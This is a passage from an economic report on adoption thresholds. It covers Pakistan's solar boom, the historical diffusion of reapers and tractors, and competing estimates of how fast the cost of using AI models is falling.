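Demand can also rise when the price stops falling. If buyers come to expect the price to fall by 2% a year instead of 10%, the longest payback they should accept rises from 6.7 years to 14. Everyone who had been waiting with a payback between those two figures should then buy at once. So a smooth fall in cost could produce a burst of purchases when it levels off.

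*Innovation subsidies versus consumer subsidies* (Torani, Rausser and Zilberman, 2016) adds uncertainty. In its model, the price of electricity and the cost of solar each follow a trend with random fluctuations, and a household can buy now or wait. It should buy once the electricity price reaches β/(β − 1) times the break-even price, where β depends on the interest rate, the two trends and the size of the fluctuations. With the numbers above and no uncertainty, the multiple is 3, the same as under the simple rule. If the ratio of the two prices fluctuates by 20% a year, the multiple rises to about 3.6 and the required payback shortens to 5.6 years. In this example, the steady fall in price accounts for most of the waiting, and uncertainty adds a little more.

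Torani and colleagues conclude that faster innovation can delay adoption. The simple rule suggests that this depends on how far past parity the household already is. A household exactly at parity buys sooner when the price falls faster, after 11 years if it falls 10% a year and after 14 years if it falls 5%. A household that would already save twice the break-even amount waits four years if the price is falling 10% a year, but buys at once if it is falling 5%.

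In their simulations, American homes and businesses shift widely to solar within about 25 to 28 years if technology keeps improving at its recent pace, even without subsidies or carbon taxes. The model leaves out installation trouble, lack of credit and the desire for reliable power, so its dates are less reliable than its reasoning. It is also uncertain whether households reason this way. PV Tech's *Grid Parity* cites market research in which residential customers wanted their money back in eight years or less. That is close to what the rule requires, but households might want the same because they expect to move or can't borrow.

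### Pakistan's surge

In the year to June 2023, solar systems on homes, farms and businesses produced 15 TWh, or 10% of Pakistan's electricity. In the year to June 2025, they produced 51 TWh, or 28%. Jones and colleagues, who published these figures, estimate that Pakistanis installed 27 GW of panels in those two years, equal to the capacity of all the coal, gas and oil plants operating in the country.

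Nobody metered most of this, so the figures are estimates. Jones and colleagues use a total of 38 GW for June 2025. A count from satellite images gave 27.5 GW, and a survey of 5,300 households and businesses gave 33 GW. If the satellite figure is right and output was proportionally lower, solar's share in fiscal 2025 was about 22%, which would still be an extraordinary increase.

Import figures are firmer but easier to misread. The Friday Times' *Pakistan’s Solar Boom Is Moving Faster Than Its Power Grid* (2026) gives panel imports of 7.6 GW in 2023, 16.4 GW in 2024 and 16.9 GW in 2025. Profit's *Pakistan’s solar boom and the state that can’t keep up* (2026) warns that commentators often assume every imported panel is on a roof, but some sat in warehouses. Renewables First and Herald Analytics' *The Great Solar Rush in Pakistan* (2024) describes rice and cement traders rushing into the business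 for quick profits. The government had also restricted imports from mid-2022 to early 2023, so part of the doubling in 2024 was probably catching up.

Pakistan's grid tariffs rose by 155% between 2021 and 2024, which pushed people towards solar. In the 2010s, after years of blackouts, the government had signed contracts that paid new power stations whether or not anyone used their electricity. By 2024 the country had about 45 GW of capacity, but summer demand peaked at 30 GW. Most of the payments were tied to the dollar, so they rose in rupees as the currency lost much of its value. Fuel also became more expensive after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the International Monetary Fund required Pakistan to cut subsidies. According to Dawn's *Going green with solar*, some households in major cities paid more for electricity than for rent.

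Chinese factories were making more panels than the world could absorb, and the price in Pakistan fell from 24 to 10 US cents per watt during fiscal 2024. The World Resources Institute notes that Pakistan charged no duty or sales tax on panels until mid-2025, when the government introduced a 10% tax. Under net metering, in force since 2015, owners could also swap each unit of electricity they sent to the grid for one they took from it. Renewables First and Herald Analytics estimate that panels typically paid for themselves in two to four years under net metering, which is short enough to satisfy the waiting rule even for a household that pays 15% interest while prices fall 10% a year.

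The grid was also unreliable. In fiscal 2025 the average customer of LESCO, Lahore's electricity company, went without power for about 50 hours, and several other companies did considerably worse. Solar competed with diesel generators, whose power cost 120 rupees per kWh, as well as the grid, so a household that ran a generator even occasionally had a strong reason to switch.

Farmers switched fastest. According to Jones and colleagues, the share of Pakistan's irrigation wells running on solar rose from almost zero to 61% between 2022 and 2025, while the share running on diesel fell from 79% to 28%. Wells may have had unusually similar thresholds because most ran the same kind of pump on the same fuel. Subsidies and small loans also helped. The number of wells grew by 16%, which suggests that cheap pumping made it worthwhile to irrigate previously unirrigated land.

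Solar mostly supplied power that people had previously gone without, for fans, air conditioners and pumps. Total electricity consumption rose by 21% in the two years, while grid generation fell by only 3%. A forecaster who counted only the grid electricity that solar could replace would have badly underestimated the surge.

Pakistan had only about 0.7 GW of large solar farms, although they had access to the same sun and cheap panels as rooftop systems. TaiyangNews' *Pakistan* reports that most of a further 2 to 3 GW of projects failed because developers could not arrange finance or start building in time. Those projects had to sell to a grid that already had too many power stations, while factory owners with rooftop panels could use the power themselves.

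### Cheaper panels or dearer power?

A Pakistani government report covered by Geo News' *Pakistan becomes world's third-largest importer of solar panels* (2026) attributes the import surge to high electricity tariffs. WRI gives equal weight to expensive grid power and cheap panels. A rough calculation supports WRI's explanation.

To compare grid and solar prices, both have to be in the same currency. The dollar cost about 160 rupees in mid-2021 and about 280 in mid-2024, so the 155% rise in the rupee price of grid power was a rise of about 46% in dollars. Panels fell by 58% in dollars, if they cost about as much in 2021 as they did in mid-2023. But a solar system also needs an inverter, a frame and installation. If panels were half the original cost and the rest stayed the same in dollars, the whole system became 29% cheaper. The two changes contributed almost equally, and together they roughly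 halved the cost of solar relative to grid power.

The result is sensitive to these assumptions. Accounting for the fall in inverter prices would give solar's own cost a larger role. In rupees, however, the same system became about a quarter more expensive, so the change seems to come entirely from the tariff. The dollar figures are probably the better guide, because the rupee's fall raised prices generally.

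In the threshold model with widely spread thresholds, halving the cost raises adoption from 10% to 28%, the same as the rise in solar's share of Pakistan's electricity. The exact match is luck, since a share of electricity is not a share of users and the price changes cover slightly different years. Still, a large, quick change in relative cost may be enough to explain Pakistan's surge, without clustered thresholds or adopters who attract more adopters.

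The end of the price crash may also have helped. Panel prices fell by more than half in fiscal 2024 but only about another fifth by 2025, and imports doubled in 2024 as the decline was slowing. Buyers who followed the waiting rule would have bought then. But tariffs had also just peaked, so we can't use the timing to tell the two explanations apart.

### Did the surge feed itself?

Many analysts of Pakistan's grid worry about a "utility death spiral". The grid's fixed costs stay the same when customers leave, so the remaining customers pay more, and more of them leave. Feedback of this kind can create a tipping point, and its size can be estimated. Bazilian and Chattopadhyay put the fixed payments to power stations at more than 2 trillion rupees in 2024. REN21's *Pakistan's rooftop solar boom* gives grid consumption of about 110 TWh, so the payments came to about 18 rupees per kWh. If universal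 solar adoption halved the grid's sales, that charge would double, and a tariff of 40 rupees would rise to about 58.

Other people's adoption would then raise the price a household is willing to pay for solar by about 45%. In the threshold model, this creates a tipping point only if households' thresholds are nearly identical, with a spread below about 0.15. Pakistan's households, farms and factories vary much more than that. Grid generation also fell by only 3% during the surge, so the spiral had barely begun.

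Early adoption also encouraged more adoption through neighbours and installers. WRI describes electricians who taught themselves the trade through YouTube and WhatsApp groups, and buyers who lost their fear of solar after seeing a neighbour's bill shrink to almost nothing. This addressed unfamiliarity, one of Yang's two obstacles, but the other, upfront cost, remains. A study by the think tank Renewables First, covered by Business Recorder, found that wealthy households and larger firms took most of the early benefits, while others who would have gained could not raise the money. Bazilian and Chattopadhyay report that 38% of low-spending households have solar, against 88% of high-spending ones. Those levels are hard to reconcile with the estimate by Jones and colleagues that 18% of all households have it, but adoption rises with income in both sources.

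Yang also expected growth to depend on ever-larger government support, and Pakistan is evidence against that. The tax exemption and net metering helped, but neither became more generous as the boom grew. By April 2025, Pakistan had 5.3 GW of net-metered systems and an estimated 27 GW of systems that earned nothing from exports.

### The change to net billing

In February 2026 NEPRA, Pakistan's electricity regulator, replaced net metering with net billing. Under its *National Electric Power Regulatory Authority (Prosumer) Regulations, 2026* (2026), solar owners pay the full tariff for each unit they take from the grid but receive only the national average energy purchase price, 10 to 11 rupees, for each unit they send to it.

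A hypothetical household uses 500 kWh a month at 40 rupees per kWh. Its panels also produce 500 kWh a month, of which it uses 200 during the day and exports 300, and it draws 300 from the grid at night. Under net metering, the panels save it the full 20,000 rupees a month. Under net billing, it pays 12,000 rupees for the night's electricity and earns 3,300 from its exports, so the panels save it 11,300. This lengthens the payback period from three years to 5.3. Under the waiting rule, buying would still be right at 5% interest, but not at 15%. A shop that uses all its solar power during the day loses nothing from the switch to net billing.

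Under net metering, a grid-connected household had no financial reason to store electricity, because the grid in effect stored it for free. Under net billing, each stored unit saves 40 rupees at night instead of earning 11 by day, a gain of 29 rupees. Jones and colleagues put the cost of storage in 2025 at $65 per MWh, or about 18 rupees per kWh. The regulator's effort to protect the grid's income may therefore have pushed batteries past a threshold of their own. Battery imports were already growing, however, so the rule doesn't explain all of the growth. WRI estimates lithium-ion imports of 1.25 GWh in 2024, and The Express Tribune's *Battery storage imports cross 4.5GW in H1* (2026) reports imports above 4.5 GW in half a year. The first figure measures stored energy and the second measures power, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

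Panel imports slowed to a pace of about 12 GW a year in the first seven months of 2026, when they totaled 7.2 GW. That pace is more than a quarter below 2025. The 10% tax, net billing, full warehouses and a shortage of eager buyers who didn't already have panels could each have contributed.

The rules for existing owners are unsettled. NEPRA's text ended the unit-for-unit swap for them too, but gave them a higher price, about 26 rupees according to Dawn, until their contracts expire. *NEPRA Prosumer Regulations 2026*, by the solar seller Feroze Power, describes a draft amendment that would leave contracts signed before 9 February unchanged. Daily Pakistan's *Blow to Electricity Consumers as LESCO moves Solar Users From Net Metering* (2026) reports that LESCO was moving solar users to net billing in December 2026.

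### What carries over to other technologies

A technology that competes with several alternatives reaches parity with each at a different price, as the two estimates of human cost on the ARC-AGI puzzles showed for AI. The price of the alternative can also change. In Pakistan it changed by 46% in three years for reasons unrelated to solar technology, so a forecast that tracked only the price of solar would have missed about half of what happened.

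Solar's lesson about upfront cost applies only partly to AI. A business that rents AI by the token can start on the day it becomes cheaper than paying staff and stop when it no longer is, so it has no reason to wait for a lower price. Waiting can make sense for costs the business can't recover, such as adapting a system to its own work or retraining its staff. If those costs are falling quickly, a business may be right to hold off long after the running costs have dropped below its wage bill. With solar, most of the cost is upfront and the power is almost free once the panels are on the roof, so a later fall in the tariff would not persuade many owners to take them down.

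Solar also had an unusually simple product. Electricity from a roof is the same as electricity from the grid, apart from the hour at which it arrives, whereas an invoice processed by AI may contain errors that a clerk would have caught. Grid power also gets more expensive as customers leave, because fewer of them share its fixed costs. Human labour would more likely get cheaper if demand for it fell, which would lower the price that AI has to match.

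## Why did small farms buy reapers that seemed too costly for them?

A reaper was a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. Farm hands had previously done this work with a cradle, a scythe with a wooden frame to catch the stalks. Obed Hussey and Cyrus McCormick demonstrated working reapers in 1833 and 1834, but farmers didn't buy them in large numbers until the mid-1850s. McCormick's business sold 29 machines in 1843 and more than 5,000 in 1859 (Rhodes 2016, *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*). In *The Mechanization of Reaping in the Ante-Bellum Midwest* (1966), Paul David used the threshold model to explain both the delay and the sudden rise in sales. Later researchers found that records of who actually bought the machines fit this explanation poorly.

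### The acreage at which a reaper paid

Owning a reaper cost about the same whether it cut ten acres a year or a hundred, but the wages it saved rose with every acre. David therefore measured the threshold in acres. Let C be the price of the reaper, d the share of that price lost to wear each year, r the interest rate, w the daily wage at harvest and L the days of labour saved per acre. The reaper pays on farms with more than

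S = (d + r/2) C / (L w)

acres of grain. Interest counts at half the rate because, over the machine's life, the owner has on average about half the price still tied up in it.

The economist Paul David assumed a ten-year life and 6% interest, so owning a reaper cost 13% of its price each year. In 1849–53 the price equalled about 98 days of harvest wages, making the yearly cost 12.7 days' wages. The machine saved 0.273 days of labour per acre, so it was worth buying for farms that harvested more than 46.5 acres. By 1854–57 the price had fallen to about 74 days' wages, which lowered the threshold to about 35 acres. Guinnane and Wright (2023), in their memoir of him, *Paul Allen David*, attribute the drop to cheaper reapers and to higher harvest wages during the Crimean War boom.

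Farms were also growing as families cleared more land. The average farm had about 25 acres in grain at the first date and about 30 at the second. *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*, a student paper on reapers in Virginia and its neighbours, puts the average 21 acres below the threshold in the first period and 5 acres below it in the second. Guinnane and Wright write that average acreage passed the threshold, but on these figures it stayed slightly below. Most farms that could profit from a reaper were therefore larger than average, and the average alone can't show how many there were.

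### Counting all the farms

A farm with twice the acreage could justify paying twice the price for a reaper, so the highest price worth paying varied in proportion to farm size. Suppose the logarithms of acreage follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.6. If farms average 25 acres and a reaper is worth buying above 46.5 acres, 9% of farms should own one. If the average is 30 acres and the threshold is 35, 29% should. The lower threshold alone would have added 10 percentage points and the larger farms alone 6, but together they add 20.

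Pomfret's doctoral thesis, *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70* (1974), tested David's model on Ontario using the whole distribution of farm sizes. Pomfret argued that David's reliance on the average had made a quantitative test impossible. The thesis also found that the causes of adoption reinforce one another. Once the threshold nears the size of many farms, changes in wages or acreage that previously made no difference can lead many more farmers to buy.

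The model reproduced the S-shaped rise in reaper use in Ontario between 1850 and 1870. The 1871 census counted 36,874 reapers and mowers there. Pomfret (1976) notes in *The Mechanization of Reaping in Nineteenth-Century Ontario* that an interest rate of 5% instead of 6% would have pushed the model's estimate above the census count. If the machines lasted ten years, this change lowers the threshold by only about 4%, so the estimate at 6% was probably more than nine-tenths of the census count. But Pomfret had no Canadian evidence for either rate, and a machine life of five years would have cut the estimate substantially, so the result is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the number of machines.

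Pomfret also reran the model with one cause removed at a time. In the model, improvements in the reaper's design mattered most, followed by larger farms, then wages and machine prices. David had ranked wages and prices first, which Pomfret attributed to David's use of the average. The design improvements affect L in the formula because early reapers needed one person to drive and another to rake the cut grain off the platform, while later "self-rake" machines needed only the driver.

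### Were the costs right?

Olmstead (1975), in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*, disputed both David's model and its inputs. David assumed that a reaper would last ten years, but an Illinois agricultural committee in the 1850s assumed five. Credit was also expensive. In 1860 the manufacturer Manny offered a machine for $135 in cash or $145 in three instalments over six months, equivalent to about 29% interest a year.

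Olmstead's revised threshold was about 93% higher than David's. A five-year life and 10% interest would raise it by roughly this much, because owning a reaper would then cost 25% of its price each year instead of 13%. The threshold rises to about 90 acres for 1849–53 and 68 for 1854–57. With the farm sizes assumed above, only 5% of farms should have owned a reaper by the mid-1850s, compared with 29% using David's inputs. These better cost figures make it harder to explain the boom by separate farms each buying their own machine.

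Olmstead at first described the new threshold as more than double the old one. Lewis Jones, who defended the threshold argument in 1977, caught the mistake. In *The Diffusion of the Reaper*, Olmstead (1979) accepted the correction but called the cost figures the least important of three objections and said Jones had concentrated on a side issue. Thresholds of 90 and 93 acres would indeed lead to the same conclusion.

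### Neighbours who shared

David's formula assumes that each farm buys its own reaper and uses it only on its own land. Olmstead drew a random sample from the McCormick company's sales ledgers and found that joint buyers bought 24% of the reapers in 1854 and 23% in 1859, not counting cases where the second person only guaranteed the loan. According to the Shenandoah paper, joint purchases made up nearly 40% of some agents' sales in parts of Wisconsin, Illinois and Iowa. Two average farms that shared a reaper in 1850 had 50 acres of grain between them, enough to pass David's original threshold, although neither came close alone.

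Other farmers hired machines. Hiring a mower in 1858 cost 62.5 cents an acre, according to one source. A McCormick advertisement of 1849 claimed that many buyers had earned back the price of their machine in a single year by harvesting for their neighbours. McCormick had reason to exaggerate, but Olmstead also found evidence of shared machines in farmers' diaries.

The ledgers alone would not disprove the threshold model. If a quarter of the machines had two owners and the rest had one, 75 of every 125 owners, or 60%, still bought alone. The ledgers can't show how much those single owners cut for other people, which is what matters for the model. *Beyond the Threshold* (Olmstead and Rhode, 1995) examined the buyers and found that a surprisingly large number had small farms. It concluded that local markets and cooperative exchanges for reaping had sped up adoption, and that economists were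 wrong to treat northern farms as self-contained units.

A hire market changes the threshold. The owner of a reaper that cuts A acres in a season needs to recover (d + r/2) C / A per acre, whatever the size of each customer's farm. Pomfret put a reaper's capacity at about 110 acres a season. With David's 1849–53 figures, the machine then costs 0.12 days' wages per acre and saves 0.27, so it is worth hiring on a farm of any size. With Olmstead's higher costs, the machine costs 0.22 days' wages per acre, which leaves much less to pay for moving it between farms.

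This explains why small farms bought reapers, but it makes the twenty-year wait more puzzling. If hired reapers were worth using on a farm of any size around 1850, it is unclear why so few farmers had used them by then. Olmstead argued that the early machines were poor. McCormick admitted that the two reapers sold in 1840 were not very useful, and Hussey's cutter clogged in damp grain. Many reapers were so heavy that they needed more horses than a small farmer owned. By the mid-1850s manufacturers had made them lighter and more reliable. Pomfret, who otherwise defended the model, agreed that better design mattered most.

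Neither Pomfret nor the Canadian historians Pomfret consulted knew of evidence of sharing in Canada comparable to Olmstead's. In samples from three Ontario counties, farms that could have gained from sharing were seldom next to each other, and the rougher ground made a cumbersome machine expensive to move. Timing may also have limited sharing everywhere, since neighbours' grain ripens in the same few weeks and the last farm in line risks losing part of its crop. A threshold worked out for each farm separately could therefore describe Ontario fairly well but not Illinois.

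Owning a reaper may also have led farmers to plant more acres. A government report of 1862 observed that farmers with machines could sow more grain because they no longer worried about finding harvest hands. If so, the boom itself caused some of the growth in average acreage that helped David's model explain it.

Another possible explanation is that farmers had more cash. Olmstead, in *The Civil War as a Catalyst of Technological Change in Agriculture*, argues that farmers have always bought machinery in good years, when they had money. The Shenandoah paper estimates that the price of a reaper fell from about 200 bushels of wheat in 1851 to 80 in 1854, because wheat prices rose and reaper prices fell. High wheat prices, high wages and larger farms all arrived in the Midwest at about the same time, so we can't separate their effects using total sales.

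Guinnane and Wright conclude that later research has not favoured the simple threshold model for the reaper. But they note that larger farms had more machinery per acre in the 1860 census, so scale still mattered to some extent. David's 1971 work on Britain identifies a cost that hiring couldn't remove. British landlords bought reapers for their tenants to hire, but many fields had to be drained and laid out differently before a reaper could work them, and tenants had little reason to pay to improve someone else's land. David estimated that the whole investment would not have repaid a loan at 3.5% before 1875.

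### Tractors in wheat and corn

The tractor spread even more slowly than the reaper. American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920, a few years after the first affordable tractors, and were still working about 3 million in 1960. Economists who applied David's threshold to tractors concluded that farmers adopted them too slowly. Sally Clarke estimated in 1991 that a tractor was profitable on farms larger than 100 acres in the Corn Belt, the corn-growing states around Iowa and Illinois, but that only about half of those farms owned one in 1929. She blamed a shortage of credit.

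Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* models tractor adoption without a farm-size threshold. Every farmer in the model can rent tractors, horses and land by the year in perfect markets, so the size of a farm doesn't affect whether a tractor is worth using. With actual prices, wages and interest rates as inputs, the model's predictions for the number of tractors from 1910 to 1960 reproduced the S-curve of adoption without credit limits, ignorance or any other obstacle.

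In the model, farmers were slow to buy tractors because farm wages, which made horses more expensive to keep using, rose late and because the tractor itself was still improving. Price alone could not explain the delay, since a tractor's quality-adjusted price fell steeply until the mid-1920s and then barely moved. Farmers guided only by price would have bought tractors as fast in the 1920s as in the 1940s.

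The model's fit shows that slow adoption can be explained without obstacles, but not that there were none. Manuelli and Seshadri also set some of the model's parameters using the same history that it explains. Their assumption of perfect rental markets is partly realistic, since many tractor owners did contract work for other farms. But in *Reshaping the Landscape*, Olmstead and Rhode (2001) found that farm size had a significant positive effect on tractor adoption, which wouldn't have happened if rental markets had been perfect.

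Early tractors were unsuitable for many farmers, as Gross (2017) shows in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*. Manuelli and Seshadri miss this because they also treat tractors as getting better for everyone at once. Early tractors had fixed wheels and little clearance, so they crushed corn and other row crops when farmers drove through to weed them. A 1922 study found that tractors could do 77% of the field operations for common grains but only 38% for row crops. A corn farm with a tractor still needed four to six horses for the other work, while five or six could run the whole farm without one. The tractor would therefore have saved one or two horses at most, and perhaps none.

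No price cut could have made such a tractor do the work for which corn farms kept their horses. Gross writes that it could not replace horses on these farms "at any price". That is slightly too strong if taken literally, because a very cheap tractor might have been worth buying for ploughing alone, and about 6% of Corn Belt farms owned one in 1922.

In 1925 International Harvester brought out the Farmall, which had high clearance and adjustable wheels and could work in both wheat and corn. The company's executives had voted in 1921 to stop funding the project, and only special funding from its president had kept it going. Rivals copied the design, and general-purpose models made up more than 85% of tractor production between 1933 and 1940.

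Counties adopted tractors in the order this history would predict, with wheat areas first and corn areas later. Between 1925 and 1930, tractor adoption rose by 0.4 percentage points more for each additional percentage point of farmland in wheat, and had no relation to the share in corn. Between 1930 and 1940 the pattern reversed. The result held when Gross controlled for farm size, wages, credit and government relief. Credit also poorly explains the early pattern, because the Dakotas were among the leading buyers in the 1920s despite a collapse in wheat prices and a wave of foreclosures. Gross estimates that Midwestern tractor adoption would have been about 26% higher in 1930 if tractors had spread through corn areas as fast as through wheat areas.

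Hybrid corn, the subject of Griliches' study, spread for a similar reason. David points out that seed companies had to breed separate varieties for each region's soil, climate and pests, and that they served the most profitable regions first. An Alabama farmer who wasn't yet growing hybrid corn may have had no suitable seed to buy.

Paying for a language model by the token is like hiring a reaper by the acre. A firm with fifty invoices a month pays the same price per token as one with a thousand, so it doesn't need a large volume of work to justify buying a machine. It still has to connect the AI to its accounts and train its staff, and whether that expense is worthwhile does depend on scale, as it did for draining British fields. If the connection costs $6,000 and the AI saves $1 per invoice, the larger firm recovers its money in six months and the smaller one in ten years. Cheaper tokens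 don't help where the AI fails at an essential part of the job and the firm must keep the same staff. If a later model can do that part, the price of AI may already be well below many firms' thresholds, and use could rise quickly with no further fall in price.

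## How fast is the cost of using AI falling?

Published figures for how fast the cost of using AI is falling range from 7% a year to 900-fold a year. Most of that gap arises because the figures measure different things.

The list price of the best models is what providers charge per million tokens for their most capable systems. The fixed-quality price is the lowest price any provider charges for a given level of performance on a given date. The average price paid is customers' total spending divided by the tokens they use, so it falls when they switch to cheaper models even if no provider cuts a price. The cost per accepted result is the full cost of one usable output, like the $6.80 per invoice that the firm compares with the $5 it pays its clerk. Nobody publishes a regular data series for this last measure.

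### Why the best models stay expensive

OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens for GPT-4o in May 2024, according to Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*. In August 2026 it charged the same for its flagship, the far more capable GPT-5.6 Sol, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Some list prices were much higher between those dates. OpenAI's o1, an early "reasoning" model that writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, cost $15 per million input tokens, and its o1-pro version cost $150.

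A provider can charge a high price for an ability that nobody else sells, but rivals and the provider's own smaller models usually match that ability within months. Watkins (2026) explains in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up* that open-weight models limit what anyone can charge, because buyers can run them on their own hardware. Meanwhile, the provider releases a better model at about the old price. So the price of the newest ability stays the same or rises, while the price of last year's falls sharply.

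A better model can also cost less per task even if it costs more per token. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million for a similar score. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost fell roughly threefold. Because the number of tokens fell more than eightfold, each GPT-5.2 token must have cost nearly three times as much as an o4-mini token.

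### Where the 900-fold figure comes from

In 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, published the best-known estimates of the fixed-quality price. Its researchers picked scores that well-known models had reached on six benchmarks. For each score, they listed the models that matched it at a lower price than any earlier model had, and fitted an exponential curve to those prices.

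GPQA Diamond, one of the benchmarks, is a set of PhD-level science questions. GPT-4 scored 33% on it in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens, averaged over input and output. The cheapest model to score at least 33% cost $15 in November 2023 and $6 in late February 2024. A week later, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku reached 33% for $0.50, and by December 2024 Microsoft's Phi 4 did so for $0.12. The fitted curve falls 40-fold a year, compared with about 27-fold using only the first and last prices, because it starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's. A score of 33% is a low bar, since guessing among the four options for each question gets 25%.

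Epoch's rates of decline range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The highest rate seems to be for reaching GPT-4o's score on the same science questions, which cost $7.50 in May 2024 and 12 cents in December. That is a fall of about 60-fold in seven months, which would become 900-fold in a year only if the price kept falling at the same pace for another five months. No price in Epoch's table fell 900-fold within a year. Epoch warned at the time that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

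In a February 2026 article, Epoch added two more reservations. The estimates don't account for models that reason at length, and Epoch suspects they are unusually vulnerable to contamination, which happens when test questions leak into a model's training data and a small, cheap model scores higher than its real ability warrants.

### Newer estimates

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price of those tokens. This accounts for reasoning models that are cheap per token but use many tokens. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The cost fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. On GPQA Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest group of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Over the same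 period, the cost of running the newest and best models on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

In September 2026 Epoch AI updated its estimate of the fall in cost to 13-fold a year. The new method tracks the cost of completing tasks from 2023 onwards, using whichever combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget is cheapest. This estimate is close to the top of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found, and both methods measure cost per task instead of per token.

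Du's March 2026 study combines the prices of 318 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to many providers' models, with Epoch's records of 3,237 models and 62 prices compiled by hand. Its headline figure is a 600-fold fall in the price per million tokens, from $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, which amounts to halving every six months. But Du estimates that prices take much longer to halve within each tier, at 1.10 years for economy models, 1.55 for mid-tier models and 3.59 for flagships. For flagships, the fitted curve explains only 3% of the variation.

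The two results conflict because Du sorts models into tiers by price, with economy models costing less than $0.50 and flagships more than $5. When a new model matches a flagship's ability for $1, it joins a lower tier and doesn't change the flagship average. The half-lives therefore measure price changes within each tier and miss the drop between tiers, which is most of the fall that a buyer with a fixed task would notice. The 600-fold figure compares two models of very different quality, so it understates the fall at constant performance.

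*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the slowest recent estimate. It found that the price of a given level of ability fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Zhu scored each model's general ability from 4,605 benchmark results, then estimated each month how list prices varied with ability across all models on sale. Existing models got only 7% cheaper each year, and the average list price of models on sale rose. The entire fall came from new models that were more capable at about the same price.

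Zhu's figure depends heavily on which benchmarks go into the ability score. Six of the ten benchmarks that tie the scale together show signs of contamination. Dropping them barely changes the ranking of models, but cuts the estimated annual fall in cost from 59% to 32% in one version of the calculation.

| Estimate | What stays constant | Period | Price falls each year by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
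| Epoch AI, 2025 | benchmark score, priced per token | 2021 to early 2025 | 9 to 900 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | performance, priced per task | since 2023 | 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | benchmark score, priced per test run | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| Zhu | general ability, priced per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |
| Du | price band | 2020 to 2026 | 1.2 to 1.9 |

Epoch and Gundlach et al. track the price for a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears. Zhu averages over all the models on sale, including many that a careful buyer would avoid. The estimates also cover different periods. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026, but seven months is too short to show that the decline has ended.

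For a firm that has one well-defined task and is willing to switch providers, 5- to 13-fold a year is the better estimate of how fast the price of using a model falls. The price falls in jumps, though. Half of the decline in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and the small versions of GPT-5 entered the data. The price of GPT-4-level performance on science questions fell twelvefold in the week Claude 3 Haiku came out. A single firm's cost can therefore drop below its threshold on the day a model is released.

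Researchers disagree about what drives the decline. Gundlach and colleagues studied open-weight models, which face strong competition and so probably sell close to cost. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they attribute about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms. Du attributes practically all of the decline to software and none to hardware. That looks doubtful for 2026, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

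### What customers paid in 2026

In the summer of 2026, providers cut prices on their cheaper models but not on their expensive ones. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI lowered GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens and the mid-range Terra from $2.50 to $2. Sol, its most expensive model, stayed at $5, so it went from costing five times as much as Luna to 25 times as much. Google halved the price of Gemini 3.6 Flash to $0.75, but only until the end of the year. In August, Anthropic cancelled a previously announced plan to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5 from $2 to $3 in September.

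Models differ even more in cost per task. GTMnow's *The Token Price Collapse (And Why AI Costs Still Increase)* cites a comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which the average test task cost $3.15 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 3 cents on DeepSeek's V4 Flash.

Ramp, a company that handles business spending, found in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* that the average price American firms paid per million tokens fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that OpenAI's customers were paying 48 cents and Anthropic's 90 cents. Prices rose temporarily at each company when it launched a new flagship model, Fable 5 at Anthropic and Sol at OpenAI.

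Part of the fall came from the price cuts, and part from firms steering employees towards cheaper models. Frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% by September. Two other measures also fell over the summer. Vercel, a software company, routes requests from its customers' applications to many models. Its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) shows the average price rising almost 20% in May, holding steady in June and dropping in July. *AI Token Prices Hit Record Lows* reports that an index by the data firm Silicon Data later fell to $0.97, less than half its early-summer peak. Prices peaked at different times in the three sources, probably because their customers differ.

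The average price paid per token can also fall when every list price stays the same. Output tokens cost five to six times as much as input tokens, so the average depends on the mix. If a model charges $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, a customer who sends three input tokens for every output token pays an average of $11.25 per million, while one who sends fifty pays $5.49. Agents use far more input tokens than output tokens, so a firm that replaces its chatbot with agents may see its average price halve while the bill for each job multiplies.

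### More tokens for every task

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compares three kinds of programming work. An agent fixing problems in real software used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single reasoning question, and 1,200 times as many as a chat of several turns. Input tokens made up most of the agent's cost, because an agent sends the model everything it has gathered so far at each step.

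If every step adds k tokens and the agent takes n steps, the total input is

k + 2k + … + nk = k n(n + 1) / 2.

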